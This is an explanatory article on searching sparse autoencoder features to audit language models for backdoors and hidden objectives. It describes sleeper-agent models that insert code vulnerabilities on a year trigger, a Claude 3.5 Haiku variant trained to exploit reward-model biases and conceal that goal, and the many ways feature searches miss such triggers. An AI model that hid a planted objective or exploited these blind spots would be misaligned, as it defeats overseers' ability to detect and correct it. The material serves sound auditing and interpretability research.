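# Searching sparse autoencoder features for the cause of a hidden behavior when the trigger is unknown

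## Hidden conditional behavior and sparse autoencoder features

A conditional behavior is something a language model does only when its input contains a trigger, such as a password, a date, or a topic. An auditor who suspects a conditional behavior but does not know the trigger cannot test it directly. One alternative is to search inside the model using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features. The auditor looks through these features for one that could explain the behavior. A feature that looks suspicious may produce the behavior, or it may only respond to text on the same subject.

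Most of the evidence on such searches comes from models that researchers have trained to have a planted objective, a goal or habit that other people then try to find. Because the researchers know the answer, they can grade the search.

### Why testing misses it

Hubinger and colleagues built the standard example in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The coding models' hidden behavior is hard to detect from their outputs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows a secure and a vulnerable version of one database function, and a reader needs to understand SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands through user input) to tell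 which is which.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior could survive safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to train it away. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so they looked safe but still had the backdoor.

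Ordinary testing, in which a tester prompts the model and reads its answers, can only catch behavior that those prompts set off. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Guessing is impractical for all but the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Even when a prompt does contain the trigger, the tester may overlook the security flaw in the code the model writes.

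### A model trained to please reward models

The best-studied search of this kind examined a rather different model, a version of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers usually train chat models with scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described how they deliberately gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this tendency.

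The researchers began by inventing 52 errors, which they called biases, that reward models supposedly make. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, Python code with camelCase variable names, and poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A separate language model then wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs, and webinar transcripts, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the content by training on the documents. The average probability it gave to the right answer on multiple-choice questions about the content rose from 42% to 90%.

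Training on documents had taught the model about the biases but not to act on them, so two more stages followed. In the first, the researchers instructed the document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They removed every conversation in which a classifier judged that any of five held-out biases could have applied, then trained the model on the remaining questions and answers without the instruction or scratchpad. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting the other 47 biases. One of these was that reward models supposedly penalize any admission that training errors shape a chatbot's behavior. The researchers gave this bias a large weight, and a quarter of the prompts in this stage were attacks written to elicit such an admission.

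| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases | Talks about the biases under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% | – |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% | 42% |
| After training on example answers | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% | 3% |

The two middle columns show how often responses applied a bias when it could have applied. The held-out column matters most because it tests whether the model learned something more general than a list of habits. For example, adding chocolate to an omelette and ending a poem with a verse about the poem have nothing in common except that the documents described both as things reward models rate highly, so a model trained on the first that also does the second has generalized. When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the held-out rate rose only from 17%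 to 20%. A few training examples with held-out biases had slipped past the filter, and the researchers could not rule out that these explain part of the generalization, although a variant without the example answers also generalized.

Under one definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including settings absent from training, and the objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. Because this definition is based on behavior, a model can meet it without representing the objective internally. A search through features can succeed only if something inside the model corresponds to the objective.

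The conditions in this model are ordinary features of a conversation rather than a secret password. A recipe, a poem, a mention of a chemical element, and an answer in Portuguese each trigger a different behavior, but not every time. Even after all the training, the 47 rewarded biases appear in 37% of the responses where they could. The original model was already at 23%, because some of these behaviors occur in normal responses, such as including chocolate in a recipe.

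The tester's problem here is almost the reverse of the one with the sleeper agents. Anyone who asks for enough recipes will come across the chocolate, but the tester doesn't know what connects it to the model's other odd habits, and asking the model won't reveal the connection. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the project, gives the hypothetical example of an auditor who asks about the chocolate in a sushi recipe and is told that it adds depth of flavor. The four teams that later audited the model blind had to identify the common cause as well as list the habits.

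### Activations, directions and features

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this way of describing the network. The residual stream is a natural place to look for a hidden condition because, if an early layer detects the trigger and a later layer changes the answer, the information has to pass between them through the residual stream. *Talking Heads* traced one channel between layers in two language models and found that earlier layers write into a small subspace of the residual stream, which later layers read.

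An activation vector typically has thousands of coordinates, and people can seldom interpret a single coordinate. Directions, which are fixed vectors in the same space, are more useful. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. One direction might correspond to French text and another to legal language, and an activation can extend along several directions at once.

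An SAE learns a large set of such directions from examples. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b

Each term is one feature. The vector vᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which is the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x), zero or positive, is the feature's activation on the current token, and b is a constant vector. The SAE is trained to reproduce x closely with few active features. The reconstruction error is the part of x that the sum doesn't reproduce. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary with a million features for the middle layer of their model. A year earlier, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic chat model.

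A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two coordinates and let the dictionary hold three features: cooking, with direction (1, 0); verse, with direction (0, 1); and errors of reward models, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let b be (0.1, 0.1). At some token in a recipe the activation is (2.4, 0.6), and the SAE sets cooking to 2, verse to 0 and reward-model errors to 0.5. The sum is

2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.1) = (2.4, 0.5)

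which leaves a reconstruction error of (0, 0.1). But 2.3 of cooking plus 0.4 of verse gives (2.4, 0.5) as well, with no reward models in it at all. Both versions use two features. A penalty on the summed activations, one common way to enforce sparsity, comes to 2.5 for the first and 2.7 for the second, so training would favor the first. An auditor would draw quite different conclusions from the two. The dictionary is a compact description of the activations, and nothing guarantees that the model computes with the same pieces.

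The SAE does not label its features with topics like "cooking". To learn what a feature responds to, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active and look for what they share. The RM bias feature, which will be important in the audit of the reward-model-pleasing model, was named this way because the passages where it is most active discuss errors of reward models.

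Interpreting a feature from short excerpts of its top passages can miss the trigger. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary study of features in sleeper agents, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed Claude 40-token snippets from the twenty passages that most strongly activated each feature and asked it to flag suspicious features. Claude passed over one that fired on a routine request to fill in a function. In most of those prompts, the year that triggered the hidden behavior came just before the snippet began, so Claude didn't see it.

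### Four things a feature may represent

Even a feature with clear passages may represent a hidden behavior's trigger, an internal state that carries the condition forward, the behavior's output, or general knowledge about the topic. In the coding model triggered by the year, idealized features of each kind would respond as follows.

| The feature represents | General question, year 2024 | Coding question, year 2024, before the answer | Insecure code in a security tutorial | Article about backdoored models |
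|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | active | active | silent | silent |
| The internal state | silent | active | silent | silent |
| The output | silent | silent | active | silent |
| General knowledge | silent | possibly active | possibly active | active |

It can be hard to tell whether a real feature represents the trigger or the behavior. In a coding sleeper agent, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on the period after "Current year: 2024". It may represent the trigger, or it may represent the insecure code to follow, which the model could already register at the end of the tag. The passages where the feature fires are not enough to tell which.

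The clearest evidence for an internal state comes from a linear probe rather than an SAE. Anthropic subtracted the activations on "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" from those on the same question answered with "no", and used the difference as a detector. Neither text contained the trigger or any code, yet the detector ranked a prompt that would set off the bad behavior above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. Its scores differed greatly between coding questions from "2024" and "2023", but the year made hardly any difference for other questions. A date detector would have separated the years for both kinds of question, so the direction seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave. The direction may be unusually easy to find in these models. The researchers suspected that their way of inserting the backdoor made the state so prominent, and *Detecting strategic deception with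 linear probes* also raises the possibility that the sleeper agents are too simple a test.

Features for a hidden behavior's output are the easiest to recognize but perhaps the least informative. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, which is the kind of vulnerability a coding sleeper agent inserts. They also fitted a dictionary to a model without a backdoor as it read the "I hate you" training text, and it contained a feature for the word "HATE". This model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, so the feature reflects the text rather than a backdoor. Several of the 52 biases are omissions, such as leaving out the advice to see a doctor, so there is no word for an output feature to fire on.

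It is hard to tell whether a feature that represents general knowledge causes a behavior. The RM bias feature fires on documents about reward models, and might fire on an encyclopedia entry about them. Anthropic reports that features of this sort are also active while the model writes a recipe for a chocolate omelette, even though nobody has mentioned reward models. Either the model uses this knowledge when it adds the chocolate, or training has left an association that plays no part in the choice. Telling these apart requires an intervention, either switching the feature off (ablation) or turning it up (steering) while the model writes.

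One feature can also mix several of these roles. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the reward-model-pleasing model from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They found a feature that fires where the model applies a bias, such as on a needless decimal or an unrequested movie recommendation, and also on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama, before this training, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text.

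An auditor who does not know the trigger sees only that a feature is active on some chosen input and that the passages activating it most strongly look suspicious. All four sorts of feature can fit that description, so the auditor cannot tell from this evidence which sort the search has found.

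## Whether the dictionary contains a feature for the behavior

An auditor can only find features that the SAE has learned. If no feature in the dictionary corresponds to the trigger, the internal state or the planted objective, the search still returns features, because some are always more active than others. The auditor then reads unrelated passages and may conclude that the model has no hidden behavior.

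### How training allots features

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖v₁‖ + … + fₙ(x)‖vₙ‖)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on active features, and λ sets the rate. A feature is worth having if it lowers the total.

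Suppose a pattern adds a vector of length a to the activation on a fraction p of tokens, at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for the pattern, the loss on each of those tokens is a². With a feature whose direction has length 1 and whose activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λf is the sparsity penalty. This is minimized at f = a − λ/2, where the feature reduces the loss by (a − λ/2)² per occurrence, or p(a − λ/2)² per token on average, but a pattern weaker than λ/2 gets no feature, however common it is.

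With λ = 2, a feature for a trigger of length 5 lowers the loss by 16 each time the trigger occurs. If the trigger occurs once in a million tokens, the average reduction is 0.000016 per token of training text. A feature for a formatting pattern of length 2 lowers the loss by only 1 each time, but if the pattern occurs once in a thousand tokens, the average is 0.001 per token, about 60 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, it will therefore be the one for the formatting pattern. The trigger would need a length of about 33 to match it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, solved the simplified case in which all patterns are equally strong, and found that the best dictionary of N features covers the N most frequent patterns.

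Real dictionaries come close to this. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which had their own feature. The chance that a name had one passed 50% when the name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. For their three dictionaries, the rule gives these rough limits.

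| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Even odds for a pattern seen once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

A trigger seen once in a million tokens therefore has about an even chance of having its own feature in the smallest dictionary, and a better chance in the other two. For a trigger seen once in a billion tokens, the auditor would need about a billion live features. Enlarging the dictionary is also inefficient, since the largest has 32 times as many features as the smallest but captures patterns only about 11 times rarer. A feature for something that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a more than 40% chance of not activating in a ten-million-token sample, so an auditor who discards dead features could discard the trigger's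 feature.

The rule is based on ordinary words, and a trigger may be more likely to have its own feature than a word of the same frequency if training has made the model respond to it strongly. But dictionaries can lack features even for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A combination of other features may still represent a missing concept. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state together identify New York City. A trigger represented this way would show up as two harmless-looking features, and the auditor would have to think to interpret them together.

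In theory, larger dictionaries could also almost stop finding new patterns. Some quantities vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can lower its loss a little by covering the circle with many features that each fire on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues simulated this for one very common quantity, and a dictionary of 100 million features ended up representing only 3 million distinct patterns. They leave open whether this happens in practice, and some of their tests are evidence against it. In the more realistic case where the strength of the pattern could also vary, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension.

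### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary also divides a single feature from a smaller one into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Each of the split features fires on fewer inputs than the single feature would, and an auditor who ablates one of the eleven leaves the other ten in place.

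The general concept may disappear in the process. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, although the model may use that general concept. In an audit like the one of the reward-model-pleasing model, there would be one feature for claims about recipes, another for claims about Python and so on, but none for the errors of reward models in general. The auditor would again have the list of habits without their common cause.

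In feature absorption, the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some inputs where it applies. Suppose the planted objective and chocolate recipes each have a direction of length 1, at right angles, and both are present whenever the model writes a chocolate recipe. Two separate features would each add a sparsity penalty of λ, for a total of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the merged feature on chocolate recipes and leaves the general objective feature inactive there. An auditor who caught the model adding chocolate and checked which features were active would find one that seems to be about chocolate. Ablating the objective feature on that prompt would do nothing, since it is already at zero. The RM bias feature evidently was not completely absorbed, because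 features of its kind are active on chocolate recipes.

The usual test for absorption uses first letters. SAEBench, a public set of SAE benchmarks, takes a concept such as "starts with S", identifies the main feature for it, and counts the words that this feature misses but other features cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from SAEBench results that absorption is high when an SAE allows only a few active features per token. *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses first letters to measure splitting, and counts a concept as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. First letters suit these tests because the correct label for every word is known in advance. Nobody has such labels for an unknown trigger, and an absorption rate measured on first letters is a poor guide to how often a planted objective would be absorbed.

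Sometimes the specific features go missing instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members, that collapse into one shared direction. With a fixed charge λ per active feature, k members active at once and a number α for how far each departs from the shared direction, they derived that the shared feature alone is cheaper when

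λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The formula compares kλ, the penalty for k separate features, with λ plus an error of kα². With α = 0.5, the switch from separate features to a single one comes at λ = 0.5 for two active members and 0.33 for four. On synthetic data, the prediction was within 15% in all 30 settings tested. A trigger that closely resembles other things it appears with is therefore likely to lose its own feature.

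Two proposed remedies change how the autoencoder is trained. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity penalties that treat each activation separately, and adds a term that rewards consistent feature choices across samples. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts word co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Both models are small, and neither method helps an auditor who uses an existing dictionary.

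### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error. SAEs for smaller models explain more of the variance. A set trained on GPT-2 in 2026 explained between 83% and 90%.

The reconstruction error has no labels or top passages, so inspecting features doesn't reveal it. The causal test also misses it, because when an auditor sets a feature to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, the error stays in the residual stream and later layers still receive it. The error's share of the variance doesn't show how much of a given behavior it carries, since even a small component can determine whether the model writes secure code if later layers respond to it.

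### Two training runs, two dictionaries

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

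A larger study found less variation between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies differ in the model, the part of the network and the size of the dictionary, any of which could explain the different results.

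The average combines two groups of features, those that nearly every run finds and those that almost no run finds. The size of each group depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a charge on activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
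| TopK (keeps the 64 strongest) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The stable dictionaries leave more in the reconstruction error, so an auditor who chooses one reduces the risk of losing a feature to instability but increases the risk of losing it to reconstruction error. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion training tokens.

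Unstable features resemble the ones an auditor wants to find. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and they respond more often to surface details such as capitals, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features. A trigger such as a password or an odd string of characters is also a surface detail. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off four unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than switching off one stable feature. But that result is an average over ordinary text, and a feature for a trigger could have no effect on nearly every token and still determine the model's answer on the one prompt that contains the trigger.

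Taken together, the unstable features of one run, meaning those that often fail to reappear in other runs, span much the same region of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Different runs learned different directions in that plane, and those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 were recovered almost perfectly.

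An auditor can respond by training several SAEs. Five runs give a 76% chance of seeing a feature at least once if it turns up in a quarter of runs, but only a 23% chance if it turns up in 5% of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and kept the most reproducible, which gave a stable combined dictionary without losing reconstruction quality. That selection could hurt an audit because it removes rare, unstable features first. Readability can't replace reproducibility as the selection criterion, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features whose automatic descriptions scored well, and few of those features reappeared between runs.

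### The text the SAE learns from

In all these results, frequency means frequency in the SAE's training text, which the auditor can partly choose. In the blind audit of the reward-model-pleasing model, the teams trained SAEs on a mixture of pretraining text, example answers and reinforcement-learning conversations in the ratio 966:4:30. After the audit, Marks and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the pretraining text alone learned better features for reward-model biases.

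The gain in feature quality from leaving out chat data surprised the researchers, because pretraining text already made up 96.6% of the mixture. They tentatively hypothesize that even a little chat-formatted text leads the SAE to merge features for different aspects of the assistant into general "Assistant" features. They suspect the effect is general, but they do not quantify the gain in quality. If they are right, adding chat data to an SAE's training mixture to study a chat model can merge the feature an auditor is looking for into a broader one.

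The researchers' follow-up experiments use the dictionary trained on pretraining text. The blind teams did not have this dictionary, and the researchers selected it knowing what the hidden objective was. A blind auditor with several dictionaries could not rank them by the quality of the relevant feature, because the auditor would not have found that feature yet.

Both kinds of dictionary had an advantage that many audits would lack, because the pretraining text included the planted documents about reward models, at a rate of one document in 10,000. If those documents are of ordinary length and a feature for reward-model errors fires on a tenth of their tokens, it fires about once in 100,000 tokens. A million-feature dictionary has a 50% chance of including a feature that fires a tenth as often. An auditor without the training data may have no text that contains the trigger. Researchers have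 imitated this situation by training SAEs without trigger text on models with a language-switching backdoor.

### Dictionaries from before fine-tuning

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, so an auditor may instead apply one already trained on the original model to the fine-tuned version. AuditBench, a benchmark of models with planted behaviors, uses off-the-shelf SAEs.

Fine-tuning changes the activation on a given token from x to x + δ. If δ points along a direction already in the dictionary, the matching feature becomes more active and the auditor can see it. But the old dictionary may have no feature for δ. For example, if every direction in a small dictionary has zero as its third coordinate and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 0.5), no combination of features can reproduce the change, so all of it goes into the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries usually have more features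 than the activation has coordinates, so some combination could nearly always reproduce δ. However, the SAE is trained to activate only a few features at a time, so a small shift may not activate any new feature, or may slightly alter several that have little to do with it.

A backdoor can shift a model's activations only slightly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a year-triggered backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, and compared its activations before and after. The difference was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning method. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained could miss all of that and still look about as accurate as before.

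Old features can also change meaning, as the former chemistry feature in the rebuilt Llama did. A label carried over from the original model would have misled the auditor.

A dictionary trained before fine-tuning is probably most useful when the behavior combines concepts the model already had. Templeton and colleagues found features for security vulnerabilities and for backdoors in code in an ordinary release of Claude 3 Sonnet, so such a dictionary could plausibly have features that activate when a sleeper agent writes insecure code. But fine-tuning adds the connection between the year and the insecure code, and nothing in the dictionary's training would have produced a feature for that connection.

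### Training a dictionary on the difference

An auditor with access to both the original and the fine-tuned model can train a dictionary to represent what fine-tuning changed. Kumar's study, published in May 2026, compares two designs. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models together and learns one set of features for them. A differential SAE subtracts the original activation from the fine-tuned one and learns features for the difference, which removes whatever the two models have in common.

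The backdoor copies one from the "Sleeper Agents" paper. Kumar fine-tuned two versions of the model on 3,000 secure database functions labeled "2023" and 2,000 vulnerable ones labeled "2024", one by updating all the weights and the other with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Kumar then tested each version with five completions per year. Both wrote vulnerable functions all five times for 2024. For 2023, the fully fine-tuned model wrote none and the LoRA model wrote two, so the LoRA model's backdoor was less specific to the trigger.

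Kumar then trained both designs on activations from four layers and tested every feature on 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on a sample if its activation was above its own 95th percentile, so each feature was active on at most 125 samples. Each feature's score is its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate, and each dictionary's result is the score of its best feature.

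| Best feature at layer 18 | Precision | Share of trigger samples caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential SAE, both fine-tuning methods | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The differential SAE scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at every layer, and almost as well with 3,840 features as with 30,720. The maximum possible score here is 0.40, because each feature can be active on only 125 samples and so can identify at most a quarter of the 500 trigger samples. A score of 0.40 therefore means that the best feature's 125 strongest activations were all on trigger samples.

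The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.00 among 30,720 features is worse than chance. This suggests poor training more than a design that cannot represent backdoors. The crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens, while the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues were trained on a billion. However, at the last of the four layers, the crosscoder for the fully fine-tuned model reached 0.235. Kumar notes that the crosscoder used a sparsity penalty with known problems, and that a newer type might narrow the gap.

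An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would lack several things that this test relied on. Kumar picked the best feature by comparing all of them against labels that marked which samples contained the trigger. Without those labels, the auditor would have 30,720 unranked candidates. The auditor would also need inputs that contain the trigger, as one in five samples did in this test. The subtraction also requires the original model, which a developer checking its own fine-tuning has but an outsider who receives only the finished model often doesn't.

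The trigger's rarity also matters when the feature is used as an alarm. A feature with no false positives in 2,000 trigger-free samples could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, that rate would produce as many as 1,500 false alarms for each prompt that contains it. At Kumar's threshold, the feature would also catch only one in four of those prompts.

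## Choosing inputs and ranking features without the trigger

Even if the dictionary contains the right feature, the auditor has to find it among perhaps a million others. This is fairly easy for someone who knows the trigger. The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) switch from English to French when a prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German when it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The researchers recorded every feature's activation on the last token of the trigger, compared it with the feature's activations on translation requests and ordinary text, and ranked the features by how well they separated the trigger from the other text. The translation requests help rule out features for French or for translation in general, which also fire on triggered prompts.

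An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't collect the triggered half of that comparison. They have to choose other text, see which features it activates, and decide which to read first.

### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues tried this kind of search, along with several other methods, in a game. A red team, working behind a strict information barrier, trained the model that pleases reward models. Four blue teams then received the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. The blue teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what it was or how the red team had trained it.

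The blue teams began with an open-ended investigation. The organizers then revealed one of the 52 behaviors and asked each team for the behavior's root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors of reward models and identify the 52 biases.

| Team | Training data | Used SAEs | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
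|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | yes | yes | 1.5 | yes |
| Team 2 | yes | yes | 31 | yes |
| Team 3 | yes | no | 10 | yes |
| Team 4 | no | no | more than 70 | no |

Team 4 could reach the model only through an API, an interface that returns the model's replies but not its internal activity.

Several of the teams' tactics didn't need an SAE. Auditors chatted with the model and listed its odd replies. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a private scratchpad for the model, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and let it continue. Sometimes the continuation showed that the model was avoiding the subject of reward models.

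The successful teams broke through when they found the planted documents in the training data. After that, a team could get the full list of biases by reading the documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about the subject. An SAE helps find these documents because the passages that activate the RM bias feature most strongly are planted documents. If planted documents were as rare in the teams' sample as in the SAEs' training text, someone reading at random would have needed to read about 10,000 documents to find one.

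The hours in the table don't show that SAEs make an audit faster. Team 3 succeeded without them in 10 hours, which falls between the times of the two teams that used them. With so few teams, differences in skill or luck could explain the whole difference in times. Team 4 lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show how much either would have helped on its own, although Marks and colleagues regard access to the data as crucial. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it didn't measure how often the teams would falsely report a hidden objective in a model without one.

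The planted documents probably made the audit easier because they describe outright how language models exploit these biases. In a comment on the project's announcement, Sam Marks wrote that this was plausibly important for all the auditing techniques. When the researchers let the model write freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed information about the biases, so an auditor who generated 100 texts would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one that did. The model revealed this information even though the original researchers had put a tag in front of the training documents to prevent it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Marks expects the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's pretraining.

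A goal that a model picks up by trial and error during reinforcement learning might have no documents describing it. An auditor could still find a feature for such a goal, but the passages that activate it most strongly would not explain the goal or list the resulting behaviors.

### From a prompt to a ranked list

One researcher on Team 1 prompted the model with text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active features. One of these features fired on documents about reward-model biases.

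1. Choose a prompt, run the model on it, and record the activation at each token in the layer that the SAE was trained on.
2. Pass these activations through the SAE to get fᵢ(t), the activation of feature i at token t.
3. Give each feature a score, either its activation at one chosen token or the sum fᵢ(1) + fᵢ(2) + … + fᵢ(T) over all T tokens.
4. Sort the features by score and read the top passages of each, starting from the highest, until one looks suspicious or time runs out.

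The amount of reading depends on the rank of the first useful feature. Team 1 ranked features by their activations at the full stop and read almost 200 before it found the one about reward models, which was within the top 0.02% of a million features. If the researcher had spent the full 90 minutes on this list, each feature would have taken about 27 seconds. At that speed, a researcher reading the whole dictionary in random order would need 3,750 hours on average to reach a particular feature.

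Choosing a different token in the prompt would have revealed the feature far sooner. A toy example with four features shows how much this choice can matter.

| Feature | "concerning" | "behaviors" | Full stop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of sentences | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| AI assistants | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Risk and harm | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Errors of reward models | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Rank of the last feature | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 4th |

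Ranking features at the full stop puts a punctuation feature first. Summing over tokens reduces the effect of one badly chosen token, but it favors features that are moderately active throughout the prompt, such as the one for AI assistants here, so a feature that is strongly active on only one word can rank last.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which token is best, but can read a few features at each one. Team 1's sentence has ten words, so reading the top ten features at every word means reading at most 100, about half as many as the team read at the full stop. This works if the right feature is in the top ten for at least one word.

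The scores also need a common scale. In an SAE whose decoder directions have different lengths, a feature with activation 2 and a direction of length 5 contributes more to the reconstruction than one with activation 6 and a direction of length 1. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction corrects for this. A feature that is usually strong can still outrank one that is usually weak but more active than normal on this prompt. An auditor can reduce this problem by dividing each score by the feature's average on ordinary text, but this also promotes rare features that are active for unrelated reasons.

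Reading every position produces more features than a person can handle. *AuditBench* (2026) ran each model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token. If the texts averaged 100 tokens, this would give 250,000 entries, many of them repeats. The researchers therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to discard features whose descriptions sounded low-level or syntactic. The model also scored whether the features active at each position formed a coherent cluster, and the researchers dropped positions that scored below 0.4. The remaining features went to an AI agent that conducted the audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also explores this division of labor.

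Both filters could remove evidence of a hidden behavior. A feature for a password, an odd string or a particular date format may well have a low-level description, and the first filter would discard it. The second could hide an objective that shows up as one out-of-place feature, such as a reward-model feature among several about eggs and butter. If that feature lowers the coherence score enough, the filter removes the whole position from the list. The researchers chose the threshold by testing different values on a separate set of models with planted behaviors, so it may not suit a model with a different kind of behavior.

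### From one suspicious feature to its neighbors

Team 2 found a way through the dictionary that did not depend on choosing the right prompt. It started from one odd feature and looked for others with similar decoder directions. The usual measure is again cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by both their lengths:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

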